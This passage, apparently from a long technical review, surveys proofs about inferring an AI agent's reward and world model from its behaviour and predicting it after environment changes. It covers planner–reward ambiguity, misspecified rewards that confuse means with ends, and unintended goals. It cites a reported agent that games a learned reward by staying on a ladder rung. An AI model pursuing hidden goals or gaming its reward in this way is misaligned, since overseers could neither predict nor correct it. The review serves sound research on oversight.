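The answer changes if the coin's position varies. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward if some part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions. The corridor agent might get more reward in every episode with the coin on the right, but none of its choices would reveal this because it cannot move the coin. This gap in the observer's knowledge matters only if the agent is later given a way to move the coin.

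These theorems assume that the agents choose actions with exactly the probabilities in the formula, and that the observer knows λ and both discount factors. Developers know which discount factor they trained a network with, but the network may not discount future rewards in that way. Two networks trained with different discount factors may also have learned different goals, in which case combining their policies would give a reward that matches neither goal, or no reward would fit both policies. Cao and colleagues add that if the two settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the reward.

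### What the remaining ambiguity costs

Several reward functions can fit the same policy, and whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to do with them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ambiguity is harmless for randomizing agents if the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit such an agent rank all policies in the same order. This result covers the agents in the formula above and also Boltzmann-rational agents, which favor better actions in a similar way but earn no bonus for randomness. For a perfectly optimal agent, the reward functions that fit have the same best policies but may rank the rest differently.

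The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 means that they are opposites. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor differ at all from those in which the agent was acting, reward functions that fitted its behavior equally well can lie at a distance of 1. (For the discount factor, the agent's actions must make some difference to where it goes.)

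The impossible jump shows how a tiny change can do this. Suppose that in a new corridor the agent slips from square 3 to square 1 once in ten thousand moves. The reward of a million for that jump then adds 100 on average each time the agent leaves square 3, far more than the coin does. Both reward functions fit everything the agent did in the old corridor, but in the new one they make completely different behavior optimal.

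The theorem describes a worst case and does not estimate how often a sensible guess about the agent's goal would fail. Most people would dismiss a hidden desire to make impossible jumps as far-fetched, but they would be relying on their own assumptions, because nothing in the policy supports that judgment.

An observer can also be wrong about how the agent turns rewards into actions, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioral model. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still rank policies correctly after misjudging how random the agent is, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. If the observer only needs the right optimal policies, this assumption also works for any agent that tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to any error. If the observer gets the discount factor or the transition probabilities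 even slightly wrong, none of these models can guarantee an inferred reward within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, which need not be the agent's own. An observer may therefore see no sign that the model is wrong.

### Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

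An agent that goes right when the coin is on the left may not want the coin, or it may want the coin but be bad at finding it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer can infer an agent's reward and its degree of rationality together. They have humans in mind. An AI system meant to learn what people want from what they do must allow for people's systematic mistakes.

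Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They show that even if an observer knows π perfectly, this doesn't rule out any reward function, because for any R there is a planner that returns π when given R.

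All of the following pairs produce the corridor agent that always goes right, if the planners settle ties by going right.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-seeker | finds the best policy | 1 for reaching square 5 |
| Mistaken coin-seeker | finds the best policy, but always believes the coin is in square 5 | 1 for reaching the coin |
| Indifferent | returns "go right" whatever the reward function | 0 everywhere |
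| Greedy | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left |
| Anti-greedy | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving right, 0 for moving left |
| Reversed wall-seeker | finds the worst policy | −1 for reaching square 5 |

The wall-seeker and the mistaken coin-seeker are the explanations a sensible person would consider. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Anyone can build these pairs mechanically from any policy by writing the policy into either the planner or the reward. The reversed wall-seeker gets a negative reward for reaching square 5, and its planner perfectly minimizes its return. It therefore reaches square 5 on the second move, for a return of −0.9, the lowest it can get.

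The pairs have very different implications for how to help the agent. A helper would turn the mistaken coin-seeker around when the coin was on the left, but would keep the reversed wall-seeker away from square 5. Nothing the helper did would matter to the indifferent agent. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, without assumptions about the planner, a helper who acts on a guessed reward cannot rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret.

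### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This preference would favor sensible pairs over strange ones only if the strange ones needed longer programs.

Preferring simpler pairs of planner and reward function does little to rule out wrong ones. Suppose the shortest program for the policy takes 1,000 bits, and simple operations such as running a planner on a reward function take at most 50 more. Running any compatible pair produces the policy, so the pair must take at least 950 bits, or there would be a shorter program for the policy. A degenerate pair is just the policy with a little extra code, so it takes at most 1,050 bits. A sensible pair can therefore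 be at most 100 bits shorter than a degenerate one. The reversed pair needs only two added minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what an agent wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behavior are considerably longer than degenerate ones, because a sensible explanation must specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any one explanation includes information that isn't in the behavior.

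The conjecture seems correct for the corridor agent that always goes right. Its policy fits in one line of code, while the wall-seeker needs both a search procedure and a reward function. The conjecture is less convincing for an agent that finds coins in enormous mazes. The shortest description of that agent's policy might well be "plan a route to the coin", in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as the degenerate ones, and simplicity would not distinguish between them.

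The result depends on the choice of programming language, because the same program can be short in one language and long in another. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in such a language. They restrict it to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as choosing the largest of several numbers or putting a minus sign in front of a function. What counts as a reasonable language is an old unsolved problem, but this doesn't help an observer much, because designing a language that favors the sensible pair would require already knowing which pair is sensible.

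People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others want and how rational they are. They call these normative assumptions and see them as the way to make progress on inferring goals from behavior.

### How far this applies to trained agents

These proofs do not depend on the agent being human. Someone who knew only a trained network's policy would face the same six explanations. But developers know more than the policy, because they chose the training reward and can repeat the training with the coin in other places and look inside the network.

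Examining the agent's network could distinguish some of the pairs. A mistaken coin-seeker's network would represent the coin as being in square 5, and editing its activations to change this to square 1 should make the agent turn left. The same edit should have no effect on a wall-seeker. An indifferent agent would have no machinery for comparing routes.

The reversed pair is harder to exclude in this way, because the two minus signs cancel and the same network fits both descriptions. Someone has to decide which quantity inside the network counts as the reward. Getting the sign right matters a great deal for Armstrong and Mindermann's original purpose, because an AI system that got it wrong would use its own, better planner to pursue the opposite of what people want. It matters less to developers who want to know what their agent will do, since they can learn that from the policy.

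The split between planner and reward matters when the planner improves. With more training, an agent that seeks the coin but makes mistakes might learn to look for it, while an agent that seeks the wall would get better at reaching the wall. Knowing the policy also doesn't reveal any desire that another part of the agent always blocks. That desire could start to affect the agent's actions if a later update removed the block.

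The impossibility result still applies to inferring a goal from behavior alone, but developers can use more than behavior. They still need assumptions, such as which goals training tends to produce, but they can test these by training more agents, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution to test similar assumptions about people.

### Scoring the policy against the intended goal

Designers who know what an agent will do in every situation may not need to know its goal, because they can calculate what its policy achieves and compare that with what they wanted. Skalse and Abate write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under a given reward function, and designers can use their intended reward as that function.

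In the corridor, with the coin in square 5, "go right" earns nothing on the first move and 1 on the second, so J = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the best possible score. With the coin in square 1, the agent never reaches it and J = 0, although the best policy would score 0.9. If the coin is equally likely to be in any of the four squares, "go right" averages (0 + 0 + 1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.475, while the best policy averages 0.95. All six pairs in the table get 0.475, because the score depends only on the policy. The designers can therefore reject this agent without deciding whether its goal is to reach the wall, to avoid it or neither.

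Designers can also use Ng and Russell's inequality to test a policy against the intended reward, by substituting that reward for R and checking whether the inequality holds. Rolland and colleagues mention a related line of work, value alignment verification, which tests whether an agent is close to a target without recovering the agent's reward.

This is the best answer to the non-uniqueness proofs, and it is decisive when designers have everything the calculation requires. They need to know what the policy does in every situation, and testing a random sample is a weak substitute if failures are rare. If the coin is on the left in one episode out of a thousand, a hundred random test episodes have only about a 10% chance of including one.

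They also need the environment's dynamics, which are trivial in the corridor but not in traffic. An observer can sometimes recover a world model from a policy, but designers would still have to check that the model was accurate.

The hardest thing to supply is the intended goal, written as a function that gives a number to each outcome. Such a function is easy to write for "reach the coin", but nobody has one for what a language model should achieve in every conversation. If designers try to infer one from human behavior, they face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, now in inferring the humans' goals.

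### When the written goal confuses means with ends

A goal that is nearly right may not be good enough for this purpose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that treated eating vegetables as her goal would cook more of them, when Alice would rather have healthier ice cream.

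They prove that even a slight confusion of this sort can be disastrous, using an environment with three states. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to the means state. There the reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay or move on to the end state, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the common state. The designers want the agent to maximize its average reward per step.

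With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the means and one at the end. It earns 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the written reward function also gives some credit for a state's value, meaning the future reward that a person expects from there. Relative to the common state, the means has a value of 97 and the end has a value of 99. If the written reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, an agent that stays in the means forever earns a written reward of 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94 per step, while one that keeps moving on earns about 1.0. So the agent that maximizes the written reward stays in the means, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. An auditor who scored both policies with the written reward would prefer the bad one, even with perfect knowledge of what each would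 do. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

The shaped reward in the corridor also included a bonus for a means to an end, entering square 4, but it subtracted the bonus when the agent left. The written reward here never subtracts its bonus.

This kind of confusion can easily arise when a program learns a reward function from human choices. In one common method, people compare two short clips of behavior, and the program treats their choice as a sign that the chosen clip contains more reward. But people also care about what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single moves in this way, with enough data the program learns the value function instead of the reward function. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

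The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar problems wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a reward function learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

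## Proofs about world models and behaviour in new situations

An observer who cannot infer an agent's goal from its policy may still be able to infer what the agent knows. If an agent succeeds at enough different tasks in one environment, its choices must depend on how that environment works, and an observer can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from those choices. But knowing those probabilities and exactly what the agent is trying to maximize is not enough to predict what it will do after someone changes the environment.

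### Agents that take a goal as input

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies goal-conditioned agents, which receive as input a goal and everything that has happened so far. A robot that follows instructions is one example. The corridor agent is not, because it receives no goal as input and training has fixed whatever goal it has. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually reach any state from any other.

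The simplest goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several of these as sub-goals in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, through a series of steps that could each go wrong, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot must judge which alternative is more likely to succeed.

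The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves it)

This must hold for every goal of depth n or less. If the best possible robot would repair the machine or find an engineer 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time.

### How a choice reveals a probability

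Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a move to the right from square 3 reaches square 4 with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. An observer who knows only the agent's policy can work out p by offering the agent a choice. The agent starts in square 1 and must make ten attempts to move right from square 3, returning there after each one. It can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

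- it moves left first, and then at most k of the ten attempts reach square 4
- it moves right first, and then more than k of them do

The agent has unlimited time, and nothing it does can change how often it slips. Only the first move matters. It commits the agent to one of the alternatives, and a good agent chooses the likelier one. The observer repeats the question for different values of k and notes where the answer changes. The chances for p = 0.7 are as follows.

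| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The best agent switches from right to left at k = 7, so the observer estimates p as 7/10. In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which always differs from p times the number of attempts by at most one. The observer can estimate the probability for every combination of square, move and next square in the same way. The corridor has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 such combinations, and their probabilities make up the whole transition function.

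The observer's estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore go left at k = 6, since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, or right at k = 7, since 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. It could not make the equivalent mistake at k = 5 or k = 8, so the switch must come at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

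Richens and colleagues prove that for any transition with true probability p, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for moving right from square 3 and one for where the agent lands, and the first move adds another, so a goal with fifty attempts has depth 101. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. For δ = 0.5, it is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. So an agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one reveals nearly as much about its environment.

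Rare events are an exception. In the earlier example of the impossible jump, the slip from square 3 to square 1 happens once in ten thousand moves. For p = 0.0001, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.0014, which is fourteen times p, so an observer could not distinguish this slip from one that never happens. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a limited goal depth or an imperfect success rate may never have learned about transitions this rare.

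### Why short-sighted agents reveal nothing

The method depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider myopic agents, which are good only at goals about the next state. If the observer tells such an agent in square 3 to be in square 4 at the next step, it moves right. This shows that moving right is at least as likely to work as moving left, but the chance of success could be 100%, 1%, or even zero if moving left couldn't work either.

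Offering the agent alternatives does not help. Every move satisfies the goal "be in square 4 or be somewhere else", so the agent's choice reveals nothing. The longer goals worked because the agent first committed to one alternative, and its success then depended on the outcome of many attempts.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from the policy of a myopic agent, even a perfect one. They imagine an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for every myopic goal, so the observed choices are compatible with any transition probabilities. A myopic agent may still have a detailed world model, but it does not need one, and its policy does not prove that it has one.

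### Testing the method

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each length. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates, but the method had access only to the agent's choices.

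They used simpler questions than those in the proof, comparing a run of successes with a run of failures. With p = 0.7, for example, an agent would choose to aim for three successes in a row (probability 0.34) rather than a single failure (0.30), but a single failure rather than four successes in a row (0.24). Those two choices place p between 0.68 and 0.72.

The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

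| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped for agents with 500 steps of experience, presumably because those agents had poor estimates. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked well on average, which suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

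These agents had explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the method can extract an existing model, but not that agents trained without a world model develop one. Other researchers, however, have found plans inside networks trained by model-free methods to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that choose at random, the new proof requires a failure rate below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin for its first move, do its best from there and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, without revealing anything. The error bounds are also looser, for example 0.11 instead of 0.07 at depth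 101 with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general than the original proof requires. In that proof, "at most k of ten attempts" stands for a long list of sequences, and the two alternatives together cover all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. For agents that do not choose at random, it is enough to ask about runs of successes and failures, with only two sequences to compare in each question. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

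The theorem also holds when states are hidden. Suppose the corridor is dark and the agent never knows which square it is in. If it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually make ten attempts to move right from square 3. Moving at random is as good as any other strategy because there is no time limit. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, when it must judge whether at most k of those attempts are likely to succeed. A good agent's choices therefore still reveal p, even though the agent can achieve its goal without knowing that it has.

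Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and attributes it to defining the goals in terms of the true squares, which the agent cannot see. If the goals were defined in terms of what the agent observes, all policies would be equally good in a dark corridor and none would reveal anything. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The extension is therefore less reassuring than its title suggests, because a robot that cannot see where it is will usually have to hurry, and its instructions will usually refer to things it can detect.

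### Agents that know only part of their environment

A more serious difficulty is that real agents are better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that never choose at random and whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. It proves that if such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound over a long chain of sub-goals. For example, if an agent completes each of a hundred sub-goals 99% as often as an optimal agent does, it will complete the whole chain only 37% as often.

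This weakens one consequence of the original theorem. In principle, an observer can make the error as small as desired by using deeper goals, as long as the failure rate stays below some fixed limit under 1. For imperfect agents of this kind, the failure rate does not stay below any such limit as the goals get deeper.

Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. If the agent does well enough on these goals, they certify the transition, and the error in its estimated probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. In one comparison at n = 100, their error bound was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original formula. But to certify a transition, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The tester can therefore use the method to check what the agent knows, but not to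 learn about an unfamiliar environment.

The demonstration used a maze with 625 squares. A key and a door were at certified transitions, and a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper.

Where an agent does badly, an observer can invent a false environment in which the same behavior would be competent. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claims about uncertified transitions, where the agent's world model might be wrong or its planning might be bad. This is the ambiguity between planners and rewards again, except that the observer knows the goal but cannot separate the planner from the world model.

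### The goal is an input to the method

Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Each of the three methods derives one of the same three things from the other two.

| Given | Worked out | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| World model and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Goal and policy | World model | Offering the agent either-or goals |

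The observer chooses the goals, and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues them competently. The theorem therefore can't be used to find out what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal, or whether it would keep following instructions in every situation. Two agents with different goals of their own could carry out all the test goals equally well, and an observer would recover the same world model from both.

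The theorem also does not show how the agent uses its knowledge. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Their proof would apply even to the enormous table of actions from the example of Sally. If the table listed a good action for every goal and every history, an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from it, although the table itself performs no calculations. They conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is right in the sense that training must somehow supply the information, but a network need not have a separate part that makes predictions.

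A world model is useful for almost any goal. An agent that has learned enough to achieve the test goals may therefore have learned enough to pursue goals that nobody gave it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect any particular one. Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting a capable agent's world model to help overseers check the agent's plans, even in environments that the overseers do not understand.

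The method can underestimate what an agent knows, since an agent with an excellent world model might still plan badly. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the observer assumes that the agent would do well if its beliefs were true. The same calculation then recovers those beliefs, even if they are false.

### Predicting an agent after a change

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can predict what it will do in another. To make prediction easier, it assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility, here a number between 0 and 1, and has unlimited records of what happened after each decision. It also assumes that the agent always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own internal model. This model is causal, so it implies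 both which things tend to occur together and what would happen if somebody forced one of them to change.

The proofs also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its internal model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. This is plausible for an agent that has had plenty of practice there. But a grounded agent's model can still be wrong about anything that was not tested in training.

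An observer can rule out a decision in a new situation if that decision would be worse than another under every internal model that fits the records. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Even weak predictability would be valuable if the observer could rule out the dangerous decision.

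### Two internal models that fit the same records

The main example in Bellot and colleagues is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to help as many patients as possible recover. Each patient's blood pressure influences the disease and is at one of two levels, also labeled 0 and 1. Patients also fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways that nobody measures, such as fitness and attitudes to health.

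| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the system prefers treatment 1. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who were at that level already. Types 2, 3 and 5 are never at level 1 in the records, and the system's internal model could predict different things for them. Bellot and colleagues construct two models, called A and B here, that make the following predictions for patients on the second drug.

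| Patient type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Recovery rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under model A, the expected recovery rate is 0.8 with treatment 1 and 0.2 with treatment 0, so the system still chooses treatment 1. Under model B, the expected rate is 0.4 with treatment 1 and 0.8 with treatment 0, so the system switches to treatment 0. Both models fit the training environment perfectly, so no amount of data from it would help the observer decide between them.

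Whichever world model the system has, its goal is for patients to recover, and its behavior is uncertain only because its beliefs are. The coin-seeker in the corridor likewise went the wrong way because of a mistaken belief, not because of its goal.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues find an exact condition for weak predictability. In its simplest form, it applies when somebody fixes a variable Z at the value z and the agent has no other information about the individual case. The observer can rule out a decision d\* if some other decision d satisfies

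P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] − ( P_d\*(z) · E_d\*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d\*(z) ) > 0

Y is the utility. P_d(z) is the proportion of cases in the records where Z already had the value z when the agent chose d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The first term is the lowest average utility d could have after the change, because it counts a utility of 0 for every case where Z has to change. The part in brackets is the highest average utility d\* could have, because it counts a utility of 1 for all of those cases. If the lowest value for d is still above the highest value for d\*, no internal model that fits the records could make the agent choose d\*. If the condition fails, Bellot and colleagues can always construct two models that fit the records, one in which d is better and one in which d\* is better.

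In the medical example, treatment 1 is certain to work for types 1 and 4 on the second drug, so its worst possible recovery rate is 0.4. Treatment 0 is certain to work only for type 4, but it might also work for types 2, 3 and 5, so its best possible rate is 0.8. The difference is −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. Treatment 1 is even harder to rule out, because treatment 0 could have a recovery rate as low as 0.2 while treatment 1 could cure everyone, a difference of −0.8.

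The observer could conclude more if more of the patients in the records had been at level 1. Suppose 90% were, and the patients cured at level 1 made up 80% of everyone given treatment 1 but only 20% of everyone given treatment 0. After the change, the recovery rate would be at least 0.8 for treatment 1 and at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 0. The difference between these bounds would be 0.5, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. If nobody in the records had been at level 1, the difference would be −1 and the records would be useless.

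The observer cannot assume that other patients would respond as patients at level 1 did, because blood pressure here depends on unmeasured traits that also affect recovery. Patients at level 1 therefore differ from the rest in those traits, a problem statisticians call confounding. The assumption would be reasonable if blood pressure varied at random among patients. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits become tighter if the observer knows some of the causal structure, for instance that there is no confounding among patients who are alike in some measured respect, and if the system's model is consistent with that structure.

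Experience in more environments also narrows the possibilities. If the system has learned the effects of its decisions in several environments, each with different variables held fixed, its internal model has to fit all of the results. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no record of past behavior can rule out any decision.

Partial information about the change can help. Suppose the hospital wants to use the system for older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40% of the patients in training. Bellot and colleagues calculate that if the observer and the system both know the 90% figure but not what causes the difference, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is at least −0.55 for patients at level 1. Their lower bound for the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is −1, which gives no information.

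### Imperfect agents and unintended goals

Real systems will not meet all of these assumptions, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. The table shows what happens in the medical example with the second drug. The observer could rule out the other treatment if the number were above 0.

| What the observer assumes | Least advantage of treatment 1 | Least advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
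| The system predicts the training results exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its predicted probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues another measure of success, which agrees with at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a measure that may have nothing to do with recovery | −1 | −1 |

The second row measures error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Bellot and colleagues estimated these two figures by sampling distributions at random, so the true limits could be slightly lower.

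They also consider an agent that notices a difference between two decisions only above some threshold λ. The observer then needs an advantage greater than λ, rather than 0, before ruling anything out. This makes prediction harder but does not change the method.

The third row is the most relevant to unintended goals. The system's goal is no longer the recovery that doctors measure, but its own measure of how the disease is progressing. Among patients who recover, at least 90% also count as successes by this measure. The observer can still put bounds on what the system will do, without knowing how the two measures relate after the change. In this example, uncertainty about beliefs had already made the bounds too wide to be useful, and uncertainty about the goal widens them further.

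The records cannot justify the 90% figure, because an observer can see the doctors' measure but not the system's and so cannot confirm that the two agree. Confidence that they do would have to come from knowledge of how the system was built, examination of its internal workings, or theory about what training tends to produce. Without any of these, the observer can use only the bottom row.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

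Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be learned from observation, even if nothing about the environment changes. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the medical system regards its own decisions as fair to men and women. According to one definition, a decision is fair to a woman if it would have led to the same utility had she been a man. The system's internal model implies an answer, but no records could contain it, because nobody observes the same patient as both a man and a woman.

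Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never conclude from behavior that the system believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is close to being fair. If women have an average utility of 0.6 under some decision, the system might believe that the same patients would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 as men, so the difference could be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.4. Whatever the women's average is, this range has a width of 1 and includes 0.

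Harm is easier to determine. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harming a patient if the patient would have been better off under a baseline decision. In the original group of patients, treatment 1 fails for 40% and treatment 0 works for 40%. Compared with treatment 0, treatment 1 would harm 40% of patients if these were the same people, and nobody if the two groups didn't overlap. An observer who knows only the recovery rates can therefore conclude that, under the system's world model, treatment 1 harms between 0% and 40% of patients. The table of patient types gives 20%, because only type 3 recovers with treatment 0 and not with treatment 1, but the observer never sees the types.

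### Why the two results are compatible

The two proofs use "world model" in different senses, which is why an observer can recover a capable agent's world model from its behavior and yet be unable to tell which of two models the medical system has. Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities, which describe what follows from each available action in the environment as it is. In the medical example, these are the chances of each combination of blood pressure and recovery under each treatment, and models A and B agree on all of them. An observer could therefore offer the system thousands of either-or goals in the original hospital without learning which model it has. The difference would appear if the system could itself prescribe the second drug, because the transition probabilities would then include that drug's effects.

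To predict the system's behavior after someone else intervenes, the observer needs its causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that adapt to changes in their environment without further training when told what has changed. The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it and adding noise to it. The paper shows that if an agent has low regret after every such change, an observer who knows its policy in each case can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal, and when regret is small, the error grows roughly in proportion to it.

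They give the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward where all the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients to find out what works, so to make good decisions from the first day, the doctor must know how the earlier treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases cause the symptoms.

In their proof, too, an observer varies the probability of an intervention to find the point at which the agent's choice changes. The same method would distinguish model A from model B. Suppose a randomly chosen fraction q of patients takes the second drug, and the system knows q but not which patients take it. With model A, treatment 1 is better by 0.2 when q = 0 and by 0.6 when q = 1, so the system always prefers it. With model B, treatment 1's advantage falls from 0.2 to −0.4 as q rises from 0 to 1, so the system switches to treatment 0 when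 q exceeds one third.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such change. However, their proof that a robust agent reveals its causal model assumes that the observer already knows the agent's utility.

The theorem has other limits. The agent must cope with a very large set of changes, although Richens and Everitt expect that a less adaptable agent would still reveal part of its causal model. The theorem also covers only single decisions that do not affect the environment on which the utility depends. This excludes the corridor and other Markov decision processes, though Richens and Everitt expect to be able to extend the theorem. The theorem has rare exceptions, in which a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average, and so does not change the agent's best decision.

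Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. Suppose blood pressure and disease always change together. An agent can achieve any goal in that environment without knowing which of the two causes the other. But it needs to know this once somebody controls blood pressure with a drug, because the drug will help with the disease only if blood pressure is the cause.

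An observer can't avoid this questioning by assuming that a highly capable agent is also robust. "Robust" means that the agent will perform well after the environment changes, which is what the observer is trying to find out. If the agent were robust, its causal model would have to be close to the truth, and anyone who knew the true causal model could predict its decisions. But to learn whether its system is robust, the hospital would still have to test it on cases that involve the second drug, or find a way to read its internal model.

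## Limits on computing behaviour from a network's internals

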